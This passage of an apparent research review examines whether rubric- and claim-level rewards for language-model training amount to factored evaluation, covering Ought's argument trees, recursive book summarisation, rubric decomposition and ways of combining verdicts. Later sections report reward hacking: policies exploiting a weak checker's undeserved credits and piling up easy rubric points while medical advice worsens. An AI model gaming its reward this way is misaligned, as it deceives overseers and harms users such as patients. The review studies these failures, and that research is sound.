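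There are two reasons for caution about the HealthBench gain. HealthBench is graded by rubric, so a policy trained on any rubric may score higher by learning to cover many specific points, whether or not a patient would benefit. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench responses. GPQA questions have fixed answers, so the gain there has neither problem, but it is much smaller.

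### Checklists compared with reward models

Developers more often score open-ended responses with a reward model. They train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it gives each new response a single number without reasons. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with two well-regarded reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with their own 72-billion-parameter judge used without a checklist. Each method chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers used the pairs with the clearest differences to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO.

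| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

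The first three benchmarks test whether a model obeys detailed instructions, and the last two measure how often a judge prefers its answers on general requests. The IFEval figures use lenient prompt-level scoring. Under strict scoring, checklist training raised the score only from 72.5 to 72.6.

Checklists were the only method to improve every benchmark, but the paper's title overstates the results in the table. On general requests, Skywork did slightly better than checklists on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval. The advantage of checklists is clearest when the user's request consists of several requirements, which is also when a checklist is easiest to write.

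The two rows that use the same judge are the more informative comparison for factored evaluation. The checklist added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. Programs account for some of this gain, but without them the FollowBench score was still 73.8, 3.5 points above the judge without a checklist. One pair of responses in the training data suggests how the checklist helps. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One response was correct, and the other mixed Spanish with fragments of other languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100 out of 100. With a checklist that required the text to be in Spanish and accurate, its average scores were 95 for the correct response and 0 for the other.

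Checklist scores also predicted people's choices less well than either reward model in three of the four categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and came second to Skywork in the fourth. Evidently, an evaluator that agrees less often with human choices overall can still provide a better training signal for a particular skill. Scoring all the pairs took about four days on eight H100 chips, although using five scores per requirement instead of 25 kept much of the benefit and took less than half the time.

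### Which criteria the policy learns to satisfy

A total score can rise while some criteria hardly improve. Rao and Callison-Burch saw this in a small training run on 402 instructions, each with about seven criteria written by experts. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded each criterion separately, at a total cost of about $12. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 training steps. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and factual accuracy remained unsatisfied.

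The evidence is thin. Rao and Callison-Burch grouped criteria by keyword and used only four groups of responses at each checkpoint. They also chose step 25 because it had the best score on the same 81 prompts, and by step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629, well below where it began. When they generated new responses and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance. The pattern is still plausible, because a policy can adopt a requested format as soon as training rewards it, but a reward can't supply facts the policy lacks.

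Viswanathan and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. On FollowBench, scores on "content" constraints improved most, rising from 60.0 to 66.4 percent, while format scores rose from 60.0 to 64.0. But a content constraint in FollowBench is an instruction such as "consider inflation when discussing interest rates", which a response can satisfy by covering the topic, even if what it says is wrong. The result also looks fragile, because programs are poorly suited to judging content, yet removing them lowered the content score to 55.2, below the untrained model's score.

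Later methods have tried to extract more information from the same marks. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat criteria like exam questions. They estimate how difficult each criterion is for the current policy and how sharply it separates good responses from weak ones. Each response's reward is then the quality level that best explains which criteria it passed and failed. This can separate responses such as A and B above, which a weighted sum leaves tied. With GPT-5.5 as checker and Qwen3.5-4B as policy, the model trained this way satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with a weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. When the checker marked only the most informative half of the criteria, the result was within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all criteria marked. Each condition had a single training run, and the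 method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports the largest gains, though on a different kind of test. Weaker checkers often credit a criterion when the required content is missing, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Fan and Yoon therefore have the checker give three scores: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. They count only the lowest score. Between stages of training, they also use the policy's responses to adjust weights and reword loose criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

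Their models scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, than models trained with GRPO and a fixed judge. On the harder part of HealthBench, they scored about 3 points higher. The method also adds altered versions of each prompt and a separate reward for facts that another model can recover from the response, so these gains do not measure the value of better criteria alone.

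### Whether splitting the standard counts as factored evaluation

There is a good case that scoring responses against a rubric helps. A 72-billion-parameter judge produced better training data when it had separate requirements to mark. A rubric can also catch omissions, which a list of the response's own claims cannot reveal. Whoever writes the rubric doesn't always need to be able to write a good answer. People often know that medical advice should mention side effects without knowing what they are, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model were enough to improve on a plain rating.

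The first objection to treating rubric rewards as a test of factored evaluation is that a rubric's author decides at the outset which factors matter. In Ought's eye surgery example, the asker used subquestions to find that out. A rubric's author usually decides in one attempt, and in most of these experiments nobody breaks the decision down or checks it. An author who works from a reference answer also starts with a trusted answer to the question, which factored evaluation was meant to do without.

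The remaining criteria may not be small questions either. Gunjal and colleagues note that an ordinary correctness check fits their formula as a rubric with one criterion, so the formula can describe an evaluation that isn't split up at all. A criterion that doesn't name the expected diagnosis, such as "the diagnosis is correct", can be as hard to judge as the whole answer. In one test of Autorubric, Gemini 3 Flash marked 100 synthetic chatbot conversations for factual accuracy, among other criteria, and passed 11 of the 28 that were inaccurate. Ought's judges saw only one step of an argument, but rubric checkers normally read the complete response for every criterion, so each criterion for a 300-page report would require all 300 pages.

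In the bicarbonate question, "Recommends about 150 mEq" is easy to mark, but only because someone has already worked out the dose. If the criterion is "Recommends a safe dose", its author doesn't need to know the dose, and the checker has to work it out. Either way, one party solves the whole of the hard part. A rubric comes closer to factored evaluation when it splits that part into separate checks, such as whether the response applies the right formula, multiplies correctly and allows for the danger of overcorrection. These checks are easier than choosing a dose, though someone still has to know that they are the right ones.

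Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods also weakens the case for calling rubric rewards factored evaluation. They got their best results from a judge that read all the criteria and gave a single rating. The rubric made the judge's question more specific, but the judge never produced the separate verdicts that factored evaluation would combine.

Fan and Yoon's method goes furthest towards examining the rubric author's work. It accepts a reworded criterion only if the new wording brings the checker closer to reference judgements on held-out cases and passes a review of its meaning. But the rewording must preserve the initial rubric's requirements, so the author's original decision about what a good answer needs doesn't change.

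## One level of decomposition, and what deeper trees would add

Claim-level and rubric rewards usually split an evaluation only once, so a checker that can't settle a claim has to guess or mark it unsupported. In factored evaluation, the overseer could instead split that claim into parts, and split those parts again if they were still too hard to check.

### What a second split buys

Suppose every question splits into *b* subquestions, and this happens *d* times. The tree then has *b*ᵈ questions at the bottom, or 125 if *b* = 5 and *d* = 3. A judge answers each of the 31 questions above them by reading five subanswers. If each judge at the bottom reads one page, the judges together cover 125 pages, but none reads more than a page or five short answers. A response with 20 claims is a tree with *b* = 20 and *d* = 1.

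A second split can produce questions that the response never mentions, whereas the claims on a flat list come from statements in the response. This is a bigger difference than the number of checks, since a flat list could also have 125 entries.

Say a response about an invented drug trial contains the claim "The drug reduces the risk of stroke by a larger percentage in patients over 75 than in younger patients." A checker with a few search snippets will probably find only the overall result. An overseer that splits the claim twice, with the full trial report to hand, might get this far:

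| Parts of the claim | Parts of the parts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cut the risk by 33 percent in patients over 75 | 40 of 1,000 patients on the drug had a stroke; 60 of 1,000 on placebo did | Both true |
| It cut the risk by 20 percent in younger patients | 60 of 3,000 patients on the drug had a stroke; 75 of 3,000 on placebo did | Both true |
| The gap between the two groups is too large to put down to chance | The drug's relative risk in the older group is 0.83 times that in the younger group; the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio excludes 1, which would mean equal effects | First true, second false: the interval runs from 0.50 to 1.39 |

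Checking each entry in the middle column takes one line of a results table or one calculation. A checker that stopped at the two percentages would have accepted the claim, because 33 is more than 20. The third row shows that the trial doesn't support the claim, since the data are compatible with equal effects in both age groups.

The third row is also the hardest to think of. Splitting a paragraph into statements takes little more than careful reading, but working out what a comparison of subgroups depends on takes some knowledge of statistics. If the decomposer leaves that row out, the claim will pass no matter how reliably the checkers confirm the patient numbers.

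Deeper trees also create more chances for error. Suppose the overseer accepts a claim only if every judgement in its tree finds the step valid, and each judgement on a valid step is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. A true claim would then be accepted 82 percent of the time with 20 judgements, but only 21 percent of the time with the 156 judgements in the larger tree. Raising that 21 percent to 90 percent would require an error rate of about one in 1,500. Such a strict rule makes it hard for false claims to pass, because one failed judgement is enough to reject them, but a reward that rejects most true claims would be a poor guide for a policy.

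EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 15 percent right when it answered directly and 66 percent when it wrote out the steps. With three levels, it got 1.6 and 17 percent. Splitting the problem into steps therefore helped more, in relative terms, on deeper problems, but accuracy still fell quickly. When the problems branched, with each function calling the previous one twice, accuracy with splitting fell more steeply, from 22 percent at one level to 0.9 percent at three. GPT-3 was producing answers rather than judging them, and its scores are long out of date, but errors will compound in this way in any tree where one wrong step spoils the result.

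### Ought's trees of claims about film reviews

Ought tested deeper decomposition with human judges in an experiment published in January 2020. An expert, an Ought employee, read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. In either case, the expert then argued for it using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

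Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the root claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotes, and the judges worked on separate steps. Some saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim and the subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. None of them saw the review.

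At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers by comparing a chosen percentile with a chosen threshold, so a low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges. It then applied a weakest-link rule, under which a root claim counts as true only if every step in its tree is valid.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, of which 24 have true root claims and 25 have false ones. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. Ought cared most about avoiding false positives, so it looked for settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80 percent.

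| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Precision (%) | 100 | 82 | 91 |
| Recall (%) | 8 | 36 | 42 |
| Accuracy (%) | 55 | 65 | 69 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from only two accepted claims. Without evidence, the judges were guessing, and their median answer was 50 percent for both true and false claims. They did better with quotes to read, so the method helped them tell some good arguments from bad ones.

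The case for depth 2 over depth 1 is much weaker. Depth 2 accepted ten true claims and one false one, while depth 1 accepted nine true and two false. Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differ significantly. The setup also favored depth 2, because the experts were told to write claims that suited depth-2 trees, and judges at the top of those trees could see up to 600 characters of text, compared with 400 for judges at depth 1.

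Ought also chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, so all the figures in the table are probably too favourable. At depth 2, the best setting was the first percentile with a threshold of 23 percent. A depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgements on average, so a single very low judgement of one step could be enough to reject the claim. With a more natural-sounding setting, the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, precision fell to about 60 percent. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step.

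Nine false claims got through at that more natural setting. In eight of the nine trees, judges overlooked a missing piece of evidence, and eight had steps that were too complicated. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic view of history, which none of the subclaims mentioned. The rebutting expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and a quote can't show that something is missing.

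Another claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Hints of their real age were scattered through the review, and the rebutter was limited to 200 characters. Claim-level rewards that rely on search snippets are open to the same mistake, because the text that would correct a misleading snippet may be elsewhere on the page.

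Ought suggested adding depth by letting rebuttals be claims with their own evidence, and using larger trees with simpler steps. It hoped that a depth-5 tree would be reliable for many more claims than a depth-2 tree. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) briefly announced the results. In a comment on it, the researcher Wei Dai said that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

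A claim-level reward splits the judgement about as far as Ought's depth-2 trees do. Ought counts a single judge reading the quotes and deciding as depth 1, so a depth-2 tree splits the judgement only once, into subclaims that judges check against quotes. A claim-level reward does this too, with the response in place of the root claim and search snippets in place of the quotes. It lacks only the step at the top, where a judge asks whether the subclaims are enough to establish the root claim. The experiment is therefore evidence about the first split, but it doesn't show whether a second would help.

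### Summarising a whole book

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known trained system with more than one level of decomposition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book. The longest books needed a tree of depth 3.

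At each point in the tree, a labeller read the model's input, either a passage or a set of summaries, and chose the better of two outputs. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. They rewarded each summary separately, so a mistake noticed near the top did not lower the reward of the passage summary that had caused it. No labeller had to read a whole book, and Wu and colleagues estimated that without the tree, each judgement or example summary for a full book would have cost over 50 times as much to collect.

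For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated model summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were clearly worse on average and often read like lists of events.

Depth made this possible, since neither the model nor the labellers could have handled a whole book at once. But training on the upper part of the tree helped little. One version was trained only on the opening of each book, meaning 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that combines them. It did about as well on full books as versions trained on the entire tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The tasks in such a tree are all very similar, so a model that learns to condense passages has learned most of what it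 needs to condense summaries. The questions in the drug trial example have much less in common, so training on patient counts probably wouldn't teach a checker to spot a missing test for chance.

Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because errors built up from one level to the next. Some errors came from splitting the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues worried more about losing themes, such as growing resentment, that develop through many details, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. Adding more levels would make that loss worse.

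In Wu and colleagues' system, unlike with a claim-level reward, the model itself works through the tree every time it summarises a book. They mention distillation as a way to avoid this but did not try it.

### Recent rewards with more than one level

Two teams have recently built rewards from deeper trees, both using rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model drafts criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. Whenever more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method rejects new criteria that repeat existing ones or that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's, and it stops after 15 rejections. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20, with most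 of the growth by the third round.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 difficult pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where a judge has to choose the better of two. With GPT-4o as both the rubric writer and the judge, the results were:

| Rubric | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses, no recursion | 66.8 |
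| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0 |
| Recursive, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 |
| Recursive, weights adjusted for overlap between criteria | 73.3 |

Recursion with equal weights was 3.2 points better than the flat rubric that also used sample responses, a difference of about eleven pairs. Filtering out bad criteria may account for some of that difference. The rest of the full method's improvement came from better weights. More recursion did not always help, since accuracy with equal weights fell to 66.3 percent when the method ran until 20 rejections instead of 15.

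Seeing another strong model's responses seems to have improved GPT-4o's rubrics more than recursively splitting its criteria did. In the main test, half of the sample responses came from GPT-4o and half from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o saw only its own responses, the recursive rubrics scored between 57.4 and 62.3 percent, below the flat rubric written with both models' responses.

Shen and colleagues also trained two small models with these rubrics as the reward. On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy, as one would expect from a longer and more specific list. But the checker that computes the reward receives only the finished list and marks each criterion once, and the marks go into a weighted sum.

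Shen and colleagues also split for a different reason than Ought's asker does. The asker splits a question because it is too hard to judge, while they split a criterion because too many responses satisfy it, even if the checker can judge it perfectly well. "Gives the correct dose" would not be split if only two of the eight samples appeared to satisfy it, however unreliable the checker was about doses.

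*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Ought's idea, because it splits questions to find evidence. It trains research agents, which are models that search for sources and write long reports. The method starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, retrieves documents and asks a model for narrower questions that those documents raise. It repeats this up to a depth of 3, which gives a tree of about 55 questions. A model then works up from the bottom of the tree to write a research task and a rubric for grading reports on it.

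The rubric has seven criteria on average, drawn from about five of the questions at the bottom of the tree. Most of the tree is dropped before training begins, and the checker scores the criteria directly, as it would with any flat rubric. The tree's depth is used to choose the criteria, which rubric writers otherwise tend to do in a single attempt.

Zhu and colleagues tested what the tree added by keeping the research tasks the same and having a model write new rubrics without it. After 75 training steps, the agent trained with tree-based rubrics averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the task alone and 63.3 for rubrics written after a fresh search. Part of that lead came from a stage in which GPT-5.1 corrected the rubrics. Without any corrections, the agent trained with tree-based rubrics averaged 65.6, only 0.8 points more than with rubrics written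 from the task alone. The tree-based rubrics also had an advantage because the tasks came from the tree.

Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct test, which gives clearer support. They changed three to five facts, such as a name or a date, in each of 750 reports. The checker scored the original above the altered version 93.9 percent of the time with the tree-based rubric, compared with 86.8 percent with a rubric based on a fresh search. The tree had evidently tied the criteria to specific facts. But the test compared a tree with no tree, so a tree of depth 1 might have done just as well.

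Other recent designs relate criteria to one another without breaking them down further. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), additional criteria count only if the essential ones pass, and in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), a graph records which criteria depend on others. These arrangements change how the verdicts combine, but they don't help with a criterion that is too hard for the checker. Developers may also leave out deeper decomposition when it is available. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) adapted the prompts from Recursive Rubric Decomposition for *Prosa*, a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, but did not run that method's loop.

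A system can search in several steps and still judge each claim in a single step. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested a system on questions whose answers depend on more than one document. It ran up to three searches, each building on the last, then split its answer into claims and kept a claim only if some document was similar enough to both the claim and the question. This is a filter for finished answers rather than a reward, but it checks claims in the same flat way. Each claim's score comes from the single best-matching document, so the filter can't combine partial support from two documents. When Rehman and Yeh set the filter so that 95 percent of answers should contain only supported claims, it met the target but kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims. On most of the test sets, it left the majority of answers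 with no claims at all.

### Whether hard problems come apart at all

A more basic objection is that people are bad at splitting hard intellectual work, and that models trained to imitate people will be no better at it. A product designer who can also program makes a better product than a designer and a programmer who have to explain themselves to each other, and a business owner who knows contract law gets a better contract than one who hires a lawyer. Companies have had strong incentives to solve this problem and mostly haven't. Good engineering teams spend much of their time talking because the best solution to a problem in one part is often in another, and somebody has to understand both parts to notice.

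Relay experiments with programming puzzles gave the objection some support. Each participant worked on a puzzle for about five minutes, left notes in a shared document and handed over to the next person. One participant reported that people spent their turns catching up and repeating earlier work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone.

Sceptics grant that groups achieve things no individual could, and that production lines and markets divide work successfully. But they argue that an overseer has to split every problem it meets, including all the subproblems, and that one that doesn't split well may ruin the result.

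Defenders also say that copies of a model differ from employees. The copies have no careers to protect, and any number of them can use a method of working together that took great effort to design. Amplification also improves the copies from round to round, so those at the top of a tree would be more capable than the people in any experiment. Sceptics answer that much of the difficulty in organisations comes from passing on information, which is hard even between people who want the same thing. In a very large tree, a mistaken message could also spread upwards because each reader finds it convincing. The relay's failure did not surprise at least one defender, who had predicted that a relay would struggle with a hard puzzle even if each turn lasted ten minutes, because it is difficult to explain unfinished work to the next person.

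Claim-level rewards avoid much of this. The policy writes the response with the whole problem in view, so nobody has to build on someone else's partial work. The overseer starts from finished prose, whose statements are already largely separable. For example, the claim that a hospital opened in 1736 can be checked without the rest of the paragraph, apart from a name or a pronoun that the extractor can fill in. Only verdicts go into the formula, so no misleading message can be passed up the tree.

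The drawback is that checkers can't pass useful messages up either. If a checker finds that a claim is true but undermines the response's conclusion, it can't report that. Prose is also harder to split into separate claims than it looks. A list of claims tends to lose the "because" and "therefore" that made the statements an argument, and each statement can be true even if the conclusion doesn't follow, as with the film and the ban in China.

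So claim-level rewards answer the objection for the first split of a factual text, where the writer has already done most of the dividing, but not for claims like the one about patients over 75, where the sentence doesn't contain the questions that would settle it. To test the objection there, researchers would need to take claims that a checker gets wrong on its own and have an overseer of the same ability split them once, twice and three times. They would also need to keep the total amount of reading the same, so that extra depth did not simply mean extra evidence. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues made that comparison. Their trees show that recursion can help a model decide what to check, but the checks are still one level deep.

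## What is lost when separate verdicts are added up

After one round of checks, the overseer has a list of verdicts but still needs a judgement of the whole response. In amplification, a person makes that judgement and can ask another question if something doesn't fit. Reward training usually uses a formula instead, which combines the verdicts without the reasons behind them and with no follow-up questions.

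Most developers combine the verdicts with a mean, a weighted sum or a conjunction (which gives credit only if every verdict is favourable), or have a model read the whole list of criteria and give a single score.

### Twenty verdicts from a good checker

Suppose a checker is right about 95 percent of claims and a response contains 20 of them. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so most responses receive at least one wrong verdict. The mean of the verdicts changes little, because the checker makes one mistake per response on average and each mistake moves the mean by 5 percentage points. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so the average error in the mean is at most about 5 points.

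GRPO compares responses with each other, so a 5-point difference can still matter. The table shows how often each rule correctly ranks two 20-claim responses, one entirely true and the other with a single false claim. Figures are rounded.

| Rule | True response scores higher (%) | Tie (%) | Response with the false claim scores higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63 | 23 | 14 |
| Weighted sum, where the claim in question counts five times as much as any other | 93 | 3 | 3 |
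| Conjunction | 35 | 64 | 1 |

The conjunction almost never ranks the wrong response higher, but it usually produces a tie, which gives GRPO no training signal. The weighted sum does best, but only because someone knew in advance which claim mattered. The mean ranks the wrong response higher 14 percent of the time, which is tolerable because random mistakes largely cancel over the many thousands of comparisons in a training run. A person reading the verdicts could also notice that one claim had failed and get a second opinion on it, which none of these formulas can do.

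### Training finds the errors that repeat

The same model checks every claim, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a checker might be right about everything except vague praise, such as "critics widely admired the work", which it always accepts. If one claim in 20 is false praise of this kind, the checker is 95 percent accurate and the mean score is 5 points too high. If the policy then learns to write ten such claims and ten true ones, the response earns a perfect score although half of it is false. The checker's accuracy has fallen to 50 percent, although the checker hasn't changed. Averaging over more claims doesn't help, because these mistakes all raise the score.

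Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, and had three stronger models mark the same responses. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's marks matched the stronger models' majority verdict on 83 percent of medical criteria, and only 10 percent of its marks were undeserved credits.

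They then looked only at criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the last checkpoint. Early in medical training, the three panel models unanimously rejected 39 percent of these credits. By the end they rejected 65 percent. In science the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a checker that agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upwards. The panel can be wrong too, but requiring all three models to reject a credit makes these estimates conservative.

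The mistakes were of three main kinds. In 36 percent of them, the checker gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some. In 35 percent, it credited something the response did not state, often by inferring it from context. In 29 percent, it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the required one. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both checkers, though the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes.

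### True statements that tell a false story

Even a checker that never made a mistake could give a misleading response full marks if it judged each statement separately. For example, if Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy then goes out with John, a response that mentions John first can suggest that Amy seeing him provoked the violence, even though each statement is true.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of such stories. Each of its 1,303 items contains a source (a television transcript or a literary text), a true summary and four misleading ones. To make each misleading summary, GPT-4o-mini split the true one into events, an algorithm shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story one event at a time, presenting each event as the next thing that happened. In the easiest misleading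 summaries, 80 to 90 percent of the pairs of events are in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5 to 15 percent. Annotators checked 200 misleading summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

The researchers measured evaluators by AUC, which here is the percentage chance that an evaluator scores a true summary higher than a misleading one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 50.

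| Evaluator | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini checking each fact | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Qwen3-32B reading the whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

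FActScore does no better than chance, while the same model reading the whole text does somewhat better. Its score of 64 is still poor, so MontageLie doesn't show that reading everything at once solves the problem. A current model might well do better on the whole text, since GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and none of the models tested is newer than the first half of 2025.

A newer checker wouldn't help FActScore catch these lies. The events in them are true, so even a perfect checker would accept every claim, and the mean, any weighted sum or a conjunction of the verdicts would give full marks. FActScore could catch the lies only if its extractor included the order of events in the claims, as in "Mike was violent after Amy went out with John".

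DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, adds the missing check. It separates a text's events from its descriptive facts, such as an octopus having three hearts. It verifies both against the source and then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

DoveScore = *α* · *E* · *O* + (1 − *α*) · *D*

Here *E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, *α* is the share of all the facts that are events, and *O* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all supported, but 7 of the 28 event pairs are reversed, *O* is 0.75 and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. FActScore would give the same text a score of 1.

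DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points but beats GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one point, and it does slightly worse than the models that read the whole text on the hardest lies. It also gives up some of the isolation that factored evaluation calls for, because a single model call has to order all the events. The only relation it checks is event order, which is the one MontageLie scrambles, so an answer that misleads by leaving something out could still go undetected.

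### How a policy collects easy points

Just as true but irrelevant claims could raise the score of the Leon Wildes answer, easy criteria can make up for an important one that a response misses when a rubric's marks are added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubrics of about 30 criteria each and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another developer, grade the responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria written by practising clinicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

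One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. One was that a referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other was that the response should ask for missing context or say what to do in each likely situation.

The incentive was visible before training began, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming one more relevant item, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1 points that a simple paraphrase added. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to satisfy, and the model can produce a reminder to drink fluids far more reliably than a correct decision about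 urgency.

The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
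| Weighted sum, with an added criterion about suiting the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric, with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the list as a whole recovered nearly 40 percent. Shortening the responses by 42 percent recovered almost none of it, so length alone did not cause the loss.

The researchers propose a protocol-level rubric, ProRubric, as a remedy. Before training, a model sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a consultation, then rewrites each dimension as a paragraph describing what would make a response fail. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four dimensions: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. A response fails the first if it doesn't recommend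 urgent medical evaluation, whatever else it contains. Each dimension has the combined weight of its criteria, and a response earns either all of that weight or none of it.

This changes what the policy gains from satisfying one more criterion. Suppose a dimension has four other criteria, each met independently 90 percent of the time. Satisfying the fifth then earns the dimension's full weight 66 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing. If each of the others is met only 30 percent of the time, satisfying the fifth earns the weight less than 1 percent of the time, so meeting an easy criterion in isolation is worth much less. On the fever question, the ProRubric model's reply was half as long and met both criteria.

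A version with partial credit for each dimension reached an appropriateness of 36.3, so the all-or-nothing reward may not be what helps. Merging all the criteria into one dimension raised appropriateness to 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5, and in about two thirds of the groups every response received the same reward. In all the more successful versions, the checker reads several criteria together and combines them itself. This relies heavily on the checker's judgment, and the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a requirement that was only partly met.

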